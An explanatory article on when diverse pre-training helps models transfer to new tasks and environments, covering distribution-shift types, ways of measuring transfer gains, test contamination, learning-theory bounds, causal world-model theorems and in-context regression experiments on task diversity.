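# When pre-training on diverse tasks gives skills that transfer to new environments with little data

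## Pre-training, transfer and distribution shift: the basic terms

Transfer learning is the branch of machine learning that reuses what a model has learned from one body of data on a problem outside that data. In its most common form today, developers train a model on a broad set of tasks and then adapt it to a narrow one for which they have little data. The broad training sometimes lets the model learn the narrow task from a handful of examples instead of thousands, but it can also make no difference or do harm. Whether it helps matters most where examples are expensive to collect. He and Xu (2026) report in *What Transfers in Robot Learning* that the roughly 130,000 demonstrations used to train one robot model, RT-1, took 13 robots and 17 months to collect.

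*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot model that a team at the Toyota Research Institute trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. These came from more than 500 of the team's own tasks and from public collections. Setting a breakfast table was not among the tasks. The team then trained the model further on demonstrations of that one task.

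The long first stage is pre-training, in which the model trains on a broad set of data or tasks before the target task is known or used. The short second stage is fine-tuning, which further adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) on data from the target task. The breakfast-table demonstrations are the target data. In-context learning is an alternative to fine-tuning in which the examples go into the model's input and the weights don't change, as when someone shows a language model three translated sentences and asks it to translate a fourth.

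The robot runs a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Here the rule is a neural network that takes in camera images, the robot's posture and a written instruction, and outputs the next movements. To do this, the network computes internal features, called its representation, which might include where the rim of a plate is or whether the gripper has closed on something. Clearing a table and loading a dishwasher could use the same features, and much of the hope for pre-training depends on this kind of sharing.

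The task is the goal, in this case a laid table. In other studies it is an input-output rule, such as a particular line that a model must fit to points. The environment is the setting in which the robot acts. He and Xu define it by six items: the observations, the underlying states, the available actions, the dynamics by which actions change states, how states produce observations, and the task itself. Taking the task out of that list lets us study what happens when only the task changes, or when only the other items change.

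### New instances, new tasks, new environments

A claim that a model "generalises" can concern any of three things, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.

The least demanding kind of transfer is to new instances of a known task, such as making the same breakfast with different cups in different places. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels a program generates from random seeds. An agent trains on 200 levels of a game and is then tested on the full range of levels in the same game.

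A new task in a known environment is harder. The arms, cameras and physics are familiar, but the goal is new, as in the breakfast table example. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2025) calls this task generalisation. Only the reward changes, which is the signal that scores the agent's behaviour.

A new environment differs in its observations, actions or rules. If the breakfast policy is moved to an arm with a different number of joints, the policy's commands no longer fit the arm. He and Xu point out that robots with different bodies do not share one space of observations and actions, so a policy needs a common interface before it can transfer between them.

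In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a simulated grid world, Banyan, in which some of these changes can be made separately. The agent gathers objects and combines them into a goal object. The experimenters can change the map, the objects, or the shape of the recipe, which determines the sub-goals and their order. The agent can reuse a known order of steps when the map or objects are new, but it needs a new order when the recipe shape is new. The rules for what two objects make when combined never change, so even the hardest of these tests involves new tasks, not new environments.

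### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If x is the input and y is the right answer, the shift can be in p(x), the distribution of inputs, in p(y|x), the distribution of answers for a given input, or in both.

If only the inputs change, the shift is a covariate shift. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of dogs and then given drawings of dogs. The correct label is still "dog", so the rule linking images to labels hasn't changed, and a good enough representation could in principle let the model classify the drawings correctly.

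Better features don't help if the rule changes. If the next household wants the forks on the right, the table looks the same but the correct action is different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the standard term, concept shift, for cases like this, where p(y|x) changes but p(x) stays the same. The model can learn of the change only from target data or an explicit instruction. The same work distinguishes label shift, where the mix of answers changes but the inputs belonging to each answer look the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change.

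Agents also face changed dynamics, where the same action has a different effect. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a car on a different road surface. Jeen trained agents in simulated bodies whose mass and damping were 0.5 or 1.5 times the usual values, then tested them at 1.0 and 2.0 times. At 1.0, which lies between the training values, the agent has to interpolate. At 2.0 it has to extrapolate, which is usually harder. Whether a shift counts as changed dynamics or a changed rule can depend on the program's task. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes a junction where the same number of cars per lane is followed, a minute later, by quite different traffic from before. This is a changed rule for a program that forecasts traffic, but changed dynamics for one that sets the signals.

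In the remaining kind of shift, familiar parts appear in a new combination. Solving such a task is called compositional generalisation. Kirk and colleagues illustrate it with block-stacking. An agent that has mastered the basics may have to build an arrangement it never practised, use more blocks than it ever has, or handle blocks of a new colour, which doesn't affect the physics. A model can have one of these abilities without the others.

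### Four ways to measure a gain

A transfer gain is measured against a from-scratch baseline, which is the same kind of model trained only on the target data. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, set out the measures that most later work uses, all of which are read from a pair of learning curves. The invented curves below show the share of successful attempts at the breakfast table after different numbers of demonstrations.

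| Target demonstrations | 0 | 10 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, then fine-tuned | 20% | 45% | 60% | 70% | 75% | 78% |
| From scratch | 0% | 5% | 30% | 60% | 75% | 85% |

Pre-training raises the zero-shot score, which is measured with no target examples, by 20 points. Taylor and Stone call this gain the jumpstart, and they object that it does not measure learning on the target.

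The gain in score from pre-training depends on the number of target examples at which it is measured. Pre-training adds 40 points with 10 demonstrations, which is a few-shot test, and no points with 1,000.

One can also fix the score and count the data needed to reach it. To reach 60% success, the pre-trained model needs 50 demonstrations and the from-scratch model needs 200. The 150 extra demonstrations are the effective data transferred, meaning the additional target data that a from-scratch model of the same size would need to match the pre-trained one. But at 75% success, pre-training no longer reduces the data needed, and only the from-scratch model reaches 80%. Taylor and Stone object that the threshold in this measure may be arbitrary, and in this example the choice of threshold determines whether pre-training appears to help.

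With ample data, pre-training lowers the final score by 7 points. Negative transfer means that pre-training gives worse results than no pre-training with the same amount of target data. A final score can also be hard to measure, because it may be unclear when a learner has stopped improving, or training it for that long may take too many resources.

So a paper could truthfully report this pair of models as a large gain, no gain or a loss. Real curves may not cross as these do, but ties do occur. Jeen pre-trained agents on one small dataset and fine-tuned them on a fuller one. After 250,000 learning steps, the pre-trained agents did no better than agents trained from scratch.

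The measured benefit of pre-training also depends on two further choices. One is whether to count the training effort spent on pre-training. Taylor and Stone found that most of the methods they surveyed did not count it, which is fair if the pre-trained model already exists but overstates the benefit if someone must build it for this one target. The other is how carefully the experimenter tunes the pre-trained model and the model trained from scratch. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, pre-trained small networks on sixteen properties of permutations (orderings of a list) and then fine-tuned them on twenty examples of a new property. The pre-trained networks beat randomly initialised ones by 11.7 percentage points at a low learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, but by 3.0 points at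 a rate thirty times higher.

### Count, volume, relevance and leakage

Suppose a model pre-trained on 400 tasks does better on a new task than a model pre-trained on 100. Greater task diversity may explain the difference, but three other things may have changed along with it.

The number of pre-training tasks is easily confounded with the amount of data. If each task brings its own demonstrations, four times the tasks means four times the data. When the Toyota team pre-trained on a quarter, half and all of the tasks in its own collection, each cut removed demonstrations along with tasks. Holding the total fixed instead means that each task gets fewer examples as tasks are added. Meng and colleagues trained every model for 20,000 steps of 64 examples, or 1.28 million examples in all. If the tasks share these equally, a model with four tasks sees 320,000 examples of each, and a model with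 sixteen sees 80,000. An experimenter who varies the number of tasks can fix the total or the examples per task, but not both, so a convincing study runs the comparison both ways.

Relevance is harder to control because each added task may be close to the target. Coverage is the extent to which the pre-training tasks contain the features, skills or situations that the target requires. It can rise with the number of tasks, but ten well-chosen tasks may cover a target that a thousand others miss. To separate the effect of coverage from that of task count, researchers can hold the number of tasks and the volume of data constant while replacing the task closest to the target with an unrelated one.

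Task counts also mean different things in different studies. Task diversity covers both how many tasks there are and how widely they differ, and it has no common unit. Meng and colleagues use up to sixteen mathematical tasks. Seth and colleagues use up to 65,536 combinations of map and recipe, counting only the deepest recipes because each of these contains the shallower ones. The second count is about four thousand times the first, but that doesn't make its tasks four thousand times as diverse.

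A held-out task is one that experimenters keep out of training so that they can use it as a test. Leakage occurs when the training data is so relevant to the held-out task that the test no longer measures transfer. Experimenters can't easily guarantee that a large collection of data is free of leakage. The Toyota team found it hard even to think of real-world tasks that differed meaningfully from its several years of data, and settled on long, multi-step ones.

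A language model's pre-training data may contain the test questions or near-copies of them. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) tested the effect by adding copies of a mathematics test to the pre-training data. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Even when the questions are new, the model may be very familiar with their type. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) contrasts a model that has seen three school maths problems of a certain style with one that has seen 10,000. The next problem may require reasoning from the first model but only habit from the second, so it would be a mistake to call the second model's result zero-shot or few-shot.

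Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much familiarity with the question type can affect test scores. They compared 56 language models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, and GSM8K, a set of school-maths problems. At equal pre-training compute, models from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. When they fine-tuned every model on the same large body of practice material for each test, the lead shrank to about half a point. On two other benchmarks, the newer models led only after the questions were rewritten as multiple choice. This suggests that the lead came more from practice with the format than from memory of particular questions. Anyone comparing the models before the fine-tuning would have concluded that the newer ones were better at learning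 in general.

### Three explanations

Why should training on many tasks help with one that was not among them? Researchers have offered three answers, and they make different predictions.

Training on diverse tasks may force a model to learn general procedures. A network trained on five tasks can store a solution to each, but one trained on fifty thousand, with limited practice on each, may do better by learning how to work out a task from its examples. Seth and colleagues describe this as a prominent idea in their field and consider in-context learning the best example of it. If the idea is right, diverse pre-training should still help on the target task after all closely related tasks are removed from the pre-training set.

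A simpler explanation is that diverse pre-training is more likely to include a task closely related to the target. Kirk and colleagues give the same rationale for domain randomisation, which varies a simulator's looks and physics widely so that the real world is more likely to resemble something in training. Meng and colleagues test the idea with integers, where the target task is to find the number before a given one and the related task is to find the number after it. If this explanation is right, deleting that single related task should remove most of the gain, and adding it alone should bring much of the benefit of adding hundreds of tasks.

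The remaining explanation is that transfer needs a model of the structure that generates the data, such as the rules by which actions change the world. For agents, this explanation has mathematical support. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals nearly as reliably as the best possible agent, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct approximately how the environment responds to actions. The proof assumes that the environment is finite, that its rules don't change, and that the agent can observe all of it and get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings or act partly at random. The earlier *Robust agents learn causal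 world models* (2024) proves that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of the process behind its data.

The accounts can overlap, since a model may learn the structure from a close relative of the target. Testing on targets with no close relative in the pre-training set separates the wide-net account from the other two. To separate general procedures from learned structure, an experimenter has to change the rules of the environment, because a general way of learning should still be useful after the change, while an accurate model of the old rules could mislead.

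## What learning theory guarantees, and under which assumptions

Theorists have proved how much pre-training must help in a few simplified settings, and in some cases that it cannot help at all. Their most detailed results are about new tasks in a familiar environment and assume a simple model of what the tasks have in common.

### A common representation and a simple function for each task

In this model the right answer for task j is y = f_j(h(x)), apart from random noise. The function h, called the representation, is the same for every task and turns a raw input x, such as a camera image, into a short list of features. The function f_j is specific to task j and turns those features into an answer. The breakfast-table robot would fit the model if h located the plates and cups and f_j could work out where the gripper goes next from their positions alone.

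Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, analyse a learner that works in two stages. It receives n examples from each of t training tasks and picks the representation and the t task functions that together give the lowest average error. Then it freezes the representation, receives m examples of a new task, and fits only that task's function. The excess error is the learner's error on the new task beyond that of the true functions. With constants and logarithms left out, it is at most about

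(1/ν) · √( (C(H) + t·C(F)) / (n·t) ) + √( C(F) / m )

Here C(H) is the complexity of the set of representations the learner can choose from, and C(F) is the complexity of the set of task functions. Complexity measures how well the functions in a set can fit noise, and for linear functions it is roughly the number of free coefficients. The number ν measures task diversity.

The target data affects the bound only through m, so once pre-training data is plentiful, a new task needs on the order of C(F) examples. A learner that starts from scratch must also learn the representation, so its error is about √((C(H) + C(F)) / m). If most of the complexity lies in the representation, as in a deep network with a simple last layer, pre-training can greatly reduce the number of target examples needed.

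The other half of the formula is the error from learning the representation from limited data. The fraction under its root equals C(H)/(n·t) + C(F)/n. The first term, for the representation, shrinks as the total number of examples n·t grows. The second, for the task functions, doesn't shrink as t grows, because each task has its own function to learn. This helps separate the effect of task count from that of data volume. If the total n·t stays fixed, splitting it among more tasks makes the fraction larger, so extra tasks can improve the guarantee only by raising ν.

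Tripuraneni and colleagues trace the general theory to Jonathan Baxter's work of 2000, which treated tasks as random draws from a distribution of tasks that share features. In 2016, Maurer and colleagues proved a bound that falls as 1/√t + 1/√m, where t is the number of training tasks and m is the number of examples from the new task. The rate doesn't include the number of examples per training task, so with 20 tasks, even a million examples of each would not improve it. No one can improve the rate by assuming only random draws, because 20 draws give limited information about the next one. To get past this limit, Tripuraneni and colleagues replaced the random draws with the assumption that the training tasks cover what the new task needs.

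Their definition of task diversity makes this assumption precise by comparing two gaps. Take any candidate representation, fit the best possible task function on top of it for each training task, and note how much worse the result is than the truth. The average over the training tasks is the training gap. The worst-case gap is the same quantity for the least favourable new task in the family to which one hopes to transfer. The training tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if, for every candidate representation,

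worst-case gap ≤ (training gap) / ν + ε

Pre-training controls only the gap on the training tasks, and the error bound multiplies that gap by 1/ν to limit the gap on the new task. A representation that works well on the training tasks therefore can't work badly on a new one when ν is large, though it can when ν is close to zero.

### Ten useful directions among a thousand

Suppose each input is a list of 1,000 numbers, and the answer to each task is a weighted sum of them plus noise. Suppose also that the weight vectors of all tasks lie in one 10-dimensional subspace. Then all tasks use the same ten features, each a weighted sum of the 1,000 numbers, and differ only in how they weight these features.

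A learner starting from scratch has 1,000 unknown weights. With fewer than 1,000 examples, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, so the learner can't tell from the data which one is right. If pre-training has already found the ten features, only ten unknowns remain. Ten examples would determine them if there were no noise, and noise raises the number needed to a modest multiple of ten.

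*Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) proves a sharper bound for this linear case. With d input dimensions, k shared features, noise of variance σ², n·t pre-training examples in total and m target examples, the excess error is on the order of σ²·(d·k/(n·t) + k/m), compared with σ²·d/m when training from scratch. Suppose d = 1,000, k = 10 and σ² = 1, with 20 training tasks of 5,000 examples each. The representation then contributes 10,000/100,000 = 0.1 to the error, and learning from 100 target examples contributes 10/100 = 0.1. A learner trained from scratch needs about 5,000 target examples to reach the same total of 0.2, so the effective data transferred is about 4,900 examples. These figures are rough because the bound omits constants and a logarithmic factor, and they don't count the 100,000 examples used in pre-training.

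In the formula, the 0.1 error remains however many target examples arrive, because the learner never corrects its frozen representation. A learner trained from scratch has no such minimum error, so with enough data it can outperform the pre-trained model, as in the invented breakfast-table curves.

The new task needn't resemble any training task. For example, ten training tasks might each use a different feature, while the new task uses all ten equally. If the features are independent and equally variable, the new task's answers have a correlation of only about 0.32 with those of each training task, yet the frozen features are exactly the ones required. With a few hundred training tasks spread evenly over the ten feature directions, removing the one most similar to the new task would have almost no effect on performance. In this model, a large gain is possible without a close relative of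 the new task in the pre-training set, which counts against the view that diverse pre-training works only by happening to include one.

Now suppose there are 1,000 training tasks, all of which use only nine of the ten features, while the new task depends on the tenth alone. A representation with nine correct features and an arbitrary tenth fits every training task perfectly, so pre-training cannot identify the right tenth feature. A representation with the wrong one has a training gap of zero but a positive worst-case gap, so no positive ν satisfies the definition with ε = 0. If the tenth feature varies independently of the other nine, they are useless for the new task. The learner then has to search the remaining 991 dimensions of the raw inputs, which again takes on the order of 1,000 examples. Even a million training tasks would not reduce that number if they all used the same nine features.

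Training tasks can also cover some directions only thinly. In the linear case, the diversity ν is roughly the average squared weight that the training tasks place on their least-used direction. Ten tasks with one unit of weight each, one per direction, give ν = 0.1. If only one task in 1,000 uses the tenth direction, ν falls to 0.001, even though there are a hundred times as many tasks. This drop can reflect worse learning as well as an artefact of the formula. When each task has few examples, a learner limited to ten features may use its tenth to fit noise in the other 999 tasks.

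Du and colleagues also require the pre-training inputs to vary in every direction in which the target inputs vary, and their bound worsens in proportion as the variation in any such direction shrinks. If one of the 1,000 input numbers is constant throughout pre-training, the learner can't find out how the features depend on it, even if every task uses it. The proof also needs at least 2k training tasks (20 in the example) and more than d examples of each. The bound applies to an average new task, one that doesn't depend on any feature much more than the others. For a single fixed task, the bound can be up to k times larger.

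Other work suggests that the linear result does not depend on these details. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (2020) proves lower as well as upper bounds on the data needed to learn a shared subspace, so any method needs some minimum amount. *Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression* (2025) drops the requirement that the data follow a linear model exactly, and a new task with an accurate representation still needs only somewhat more examples than there are shared features. Du and colleagues show that the number of features need not be strictly limited either. They prove a version for many features of unequal importance, in which pre-training in effect gives more weight to the features that proved useful and less to the rest, and they extend it to networks with one hidden layer.

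The theory differs from common practice in several ways. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that all tasks draw inputs from the same distribution, that the true functions are among those the learner can choose, and that the learner finds the best fit. Their learner also freezes its representation, whereas fine-tuning usually adjusts the whole network, a case they leave to future work. In-context learning differs from both, and its theory has developed mainly alongside experiments on in-context regression.

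### When the environment changes

A spam filter trained on one person's mail and then given to another meets different messages and perhaps a different idea of spam. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use this example for a theory of classifiers that move from a source to a target without retraining. For any rule that the learner could choose, they prove that

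target error ≤ source error + ½·d + λ

when the amount of data is unlimited. With finite samples there is one more term, which shrinks as unlabelled data accumulates.

The distance d compares source and target inputs using the rules the learner could choose. Any two of these rules disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and d is twice the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of rules. Estimating d requires no labels for the target data. For a closely related distance, Ben-David and colleagues show that one can train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and compute the distance from its error. The higher the error, the closer the two sets are.

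The last term, λ, is the sum of source error and target error for the best joint rule, which is the rule that makes this sum smallest.

The proof takes three steps. A rule's target error is at most the target error of the best joint rule plus how often the two rules disagree on target inputs. They disagree on target inputs at most ½·d more often than on source inputs. On source inputs, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. If a filter makes 2% errors on its first user's mail, ½·d is 5 percentage points and λ is 3 percentage points, its error for the second user is at most 10%.

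Suppose instead that both users receive the same mix of mail, and 40% of it is newsletters that one user wants and the other considers spam. The distance is zero, but any rule misclassifies each newsletter for one of the two users, so λ is at least 40%. A filter that is perfect for the first user misclassifies 40% of the second user's mail.

More source data would not help. λ is the smallest combined error any rule can achieve, so a rule with source error e must have a target error of at least λ − e. This minimum rises as the learner fits the source better. A large d does not force the target error to be high, because d appears only in an upper bound, and a rule may transfer perfectly well between inputs that look very different.

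A large λ often means a concept shift, but it can also mean that the learner's rules are too simple. For example, a classifier that relies on fur texture may have no single setting that recognises dogs in both photographs and drawings, although a richer classifier has one. Enlarging the set of rules can lower λ, but it can also raise d, because a larger set has more pairs of rules that can disagree.

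This limits the popular remedy of training a representation that makes source and target inputs look alike. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no amount of such alignment can lower the target error if the best joint rule is bad. Unlabelled target data can't reveal the problem either, since two new users may receive identical mail and differ only in what they want. The same work describes a recent alternative, testable learning, in which the learner may reject the target sample instead of returning a rule for it.

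When some target data is labelled, a learner can minimise a weighted mix of source and target error. Ben-David and colleagues show that the influence of d and λ on the bound disappears as the weight on target data approaches one. With the best weighting, the bound is never looser than the one for target data alone. In their sentiment classification test, intermediate weights did better than source data alone, target data alone, and equal weights on all examples.

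Shared-representation theory instead uses target labels to fit new weights on the shared features. In the linear example, if two tasks weight the ten features very differently, no single rule works well for both, so one task's rule does poorly on the other. The features still transfer, because a handful of target examples is enough to fit the new weights. A failed zero-shot test is therefore weak evidence that pre-training was useless.

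### What an agent must know to withstand many shifts

These bounds use what a learner has seen to limit its later error. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt reason in the opposite direction. They assume that an agent already copes with a wide range of shifts and prove that it must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

A causal model represents the environment. It consists of a graph showing which variables directly influence which, and the probability of each variable's values given its causes. A shift is an intervention on this model, such as fixing a variable at a value, moving it by a constant amount or flipping it, regardless of the other variables. The agent learns which intervention has taken place and must act well without retraining. Its regret is the expected score of the best possible policy minus that of its own policy.

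If the agent has zero regret under all such interventions and all random mixtures of them, one can use its choices alone to recover the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the score. If the regret is small, one can recover an approximation whose error grows in proportion to the regret, though it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

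The recovery method varies the mixture of interventions until the agent's decision changes. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor moved to a new ward, to which we add invented numbers. Treating an infected patient gains 4 points over waiting, and treating a healthy one loses 2. In ward A every patient is infected. In ward B every patient has received a new drug, and we want to know how often it fails. We tell the doctor that the next patient comes from ward A with probability p and otherwise from ward B, and the doctor starts to treat at p = 0.2. At that point the expected gain from ward A, 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, must equal the expected loss from ward B, so treatment there loses 0.8/0.8 = 1 point on average. This is true only if one patient in six is still infected, so we have learned the drug's causal effect from the doctor's choices.

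The Alignment Forum post *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains intuitively why an agent must also know about the score's indirect causes. To keep the score high under disturbance, the agent has to know how the direct causes affect the score, how other variables affect those causes, and so on upstream.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including hidden ones. Its decision must not affect the environment, which rules out most robots and game players. The theorem also assumes that each variable has finitely many values, that the model includes all common causes, and that the best decision depends on the state of the environment. The result holds for almost all environments, but it can fail where effects cancel exactly and so do not show in the agent's choices. It does not cover shifts that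 introduce new variables, bias how the data are selected, or change the goal.

Later work removes several of these restrictions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves the result for agents whose actions change their surroundings, such as a factory robot that moves around and transforms products. Richens and colleagues' theorem on agents with many goals also covers such agents, but only in a single, unchanging environment. Richens and colleagues offer the agent a choice between two bets, for example that a certain push will topple a block at most k times in n attempts, or more than k times. The agent's first move shows which bet it is pursuing, and the value of k at which it switches reveals the probability that the push topples the block.

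If an agent achieves goals of up to n steps at no less than (1 − δ) times the best possible rate, a probability P can be recovered from its policy with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For a perfect agent (δ = 0) and goals of up to 51 steps, this bound is 0.1 when P is 50%. When P is 1%, the bound is about 0.02, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may not distinguish the event from one that never happens. If the agent pursues only goals due on the next step, its policy need not contain any information about the probabilities.

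Combining this theorem with the earlier one, Richens and colleagues conclude that handling new environments requires strictly more knowledge than handling new goals. For example, if two quantities always change together, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which one drives the other, but it needs to know this once someone interferes with one of them.

Two results from 2026 apply to more realistic agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* uses a narrower set of goals, each with only two alternatives. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes good average success rather than success on every goal, and notes that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will make distinctions its tasks never test.

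Most of these theorems assume that the agent knows which environment it is in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. For example, a car might approach the same bend on a dry road or on an icy one that looks dry. If the two cases need different actions, the current view isn't enough, and a near-optimal agent must remember earlier skids. For a perfect agent, no memory state at the bend can be possible in both cases. An agent doesn't need to distinguish between environments that call for the same actions.

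The theorems show that a successful agent must have certain knowledge. They don't show that diverse pre-training produces a robust agent, because the training data may not contain enough information to learn what the agent needs to know. Richens and Everitt give the example of a classifier trained on unlimited examples of features and labels from one source. Without further assumptions, it can't learn from this data whether the labels cause the features or the reverse, yet the right response to some shifts depends on the answer. Even unlabelled features from a shifted environment can in principle settle the question, which is a theoretical reason to prefer varied environments to more data from one.

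"World model" is also a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds it applied to predictive models, video generators and learned simulators, and notes that even a policy can be seen as containing an implicit model. The theorems show that someone could extract the information from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues state that they do not show that the agent uses it to plan. The theorems also do not apply to a network that merely predicts well, so whether a network trained on orbits learns the law of gravity has to be tested by experiment.

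### How far to trust loose bounds

Critics object, with good reason, that such bounds describe the worst case and are far too loose for deep networks. When Tripuraneni and colleagues apply their theorem to a deep network, the bound contains a product with one factor for almost every layer. Each factor is a cap on the sum of the absolute weights feeding into any one unit. If a unit has 1,000 incoming weights of size 0.01, that sum is 10. In a ten-layer network, nine such factors multiply to a billion. Since the error falls only with the square root of the number of pre-training examples, offsetting them takes 10¹⁸ examples, which is too many for the bound to be useful.

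The distance d of Ben-David and colleagues has a similar weakness. A flexible network can learn to tell drawings from photographs almost without error. For a set of rules that rich, d is close to its maximum and the error bound exceeds 100%, even if a dog classifier works well on both. The definition of diversity also depends on the worst case, because ν describes the least favourable new task. A new task that uses only well-covered features may still gain a great deal from a collection with ν close to zero.

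Defenders reply that the bounds still identify the quantities that matter, and an experiment by Richens and colleagues offers some support. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. Even so, as the agents mastered longer goals, the average error of the model the researchers recovered from them fell at the theorem's 1/√n rate. However, the environment was tiny, and the results matched the theorem only in the rate at which the error fell, not in its size.

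The reply is also stronger for some quantities than for others. A large λ rules out zero-shot transfer for any network, because this follows from the definition of λ alone. Within the linear model, failure along an unused direction is equally certain, because the pre-training data contains no information about that direction. A deep network might still do better in practice if its architecture favours the missing feature. By contrast, the distance between inputs and the complexity of the representation appear only in upper bounds, so they may have little effect on the actual outcome. If the theory describes real networks, replacing a redundant training task with one that uses a missing feature should help new tasks that need that feature and make little difference to the rest.

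## Experiments on learning from examples in the prompt

A network that solves a new task may have learned a general procedure, or it may be relying on a similar task from its training. The two are hard to tell apart in a language model because nobody can list the tasks in its training text. Experimenters can distinguish them in linear regression, where they can choose every training task and calculate the exact answers that an ideal learner of either kind would give.

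These experiments test in-context learning in transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The prompt contains pairs of inputs and answers that follow one hidden rule, followed by a new input. The transformer has to predict the answer to the new input.

### Two ideal predictors

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) trained transformers on prompts of up to 16 examples. Each task is a list of 8 weights, w. Each example pairs an input x, a list of 8 random numbers, with an answer y = w·x plus random noise with a variance of 0.25. Before training, the researchers drew the weights for M tasks from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Every training prompt used one of these M tasks, with fresh inputs and noise. The researchers then tested the transformers on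 the M tasks and on new tasks from the same distribution.

If only the M known tasks can occur, the best estimate of w is a weighted average of them:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ·w⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ proportional to exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)² / (2σ²) )

Here w⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th known task, j runs over the examples in the prompt, σ² is the noise variance, and the weights pᵢ add up to one. The better a task fits the examples, the larger its share of the average, and tasks that fit badly get almost none.

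If any task from the normal distribution can occur, the best estimate is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Each row of X is one input from the prompt, y contains the corresponding answers, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression fits weights to the examples while shrinking the weights towards zero, and this shrinkage matters less as examples accumulate. The method does not use the list of training tasks.

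A case with a single weight shows the difference between the known-task average and ridge regression. Suppose the training tasks have weights −1 and 1, the new task has weight 2, and the first example is x = 1, y = 2. The known-task average puts nearly all its weight on the closer task and estimates 1. Further examples don't help, because an average of −1 and 1 can't exceed 1. Ridge regression estimates 2/1.25 = 1.6 from one example and about 1.97 from sixteen identical ones. The known-task average does better when the task is the known one with weight 1. After the example x = 1, y = 1, it estimates 0.999, while ridge regression estimates 0.8.

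The training objective measures accuracy only on the known tasks, so the known-task average does better on it than ridge regression, however large M is. A transformer that behaves like ridge regression therefore does worse on this objective than it could.

### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues first trained an 8-layer transformer on 128 million prompts for each number of training tasks M. Up to about 64 tasks, its error closely matched the known-task average's, so it did as well as possible on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, and it did so with far fewer tasks than the known-task average needed.

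Because the total number of prompts was fixed, each of 64 tasks appeared in 2 million prompts, but each of 32,768 tasks appeared in only about 3,900. The transformer might therefore have moved towards ridge regression because it had too little practice on each task. To test this, the team added prompts for the same tasks, by enlarging the training batches up to fourfold and, separately, by training for twice as long. With 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra data made the transformer less like ridge regression. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks or more, it made the transformer more like ridge regression, on old and new tasks alike. The threshold is therefore where the effect of extra data reverses. Transformers below it may already do fairly well on new tasks, but training them on more data from the same tasks will make them do worse on new ones.

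A smaller transformer with 4 layers had a lower threshold, near 2¹¹·⁵ or about 2,900 tasks. When trained on fewer tasks, it first approached ridge regression and then moved away. The training step at which it began to move away grew roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. Above 1,024 tasks, this trend broke, and the model did not move away within 2 million training steps. Training for four times as long did not change the threshold.

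Two further tests count against the idea that the transformer only finds the closest known task. The team first built new tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks, far from both. With 2¹⁵ training tasks, the transformer solved these as well as ridge regression, while the known-task average failed. The team then modified the known-task average by replacing each known task with a cloud of similar tasks, using the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still beat this modified average.

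The number of tasks needed also grew slowly with the size of the problem. For inputs of 8, 16 and 32 numbers, the thresholds were roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶. In 32 dimensions, a grid with only two values for each weight has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, points, so 2¹⁶ (65,536) tasks cover only a tiny fraction of the space. This is strong evidence that, when tasks share a form, diverse training can do more than provide a training task similar to the target.

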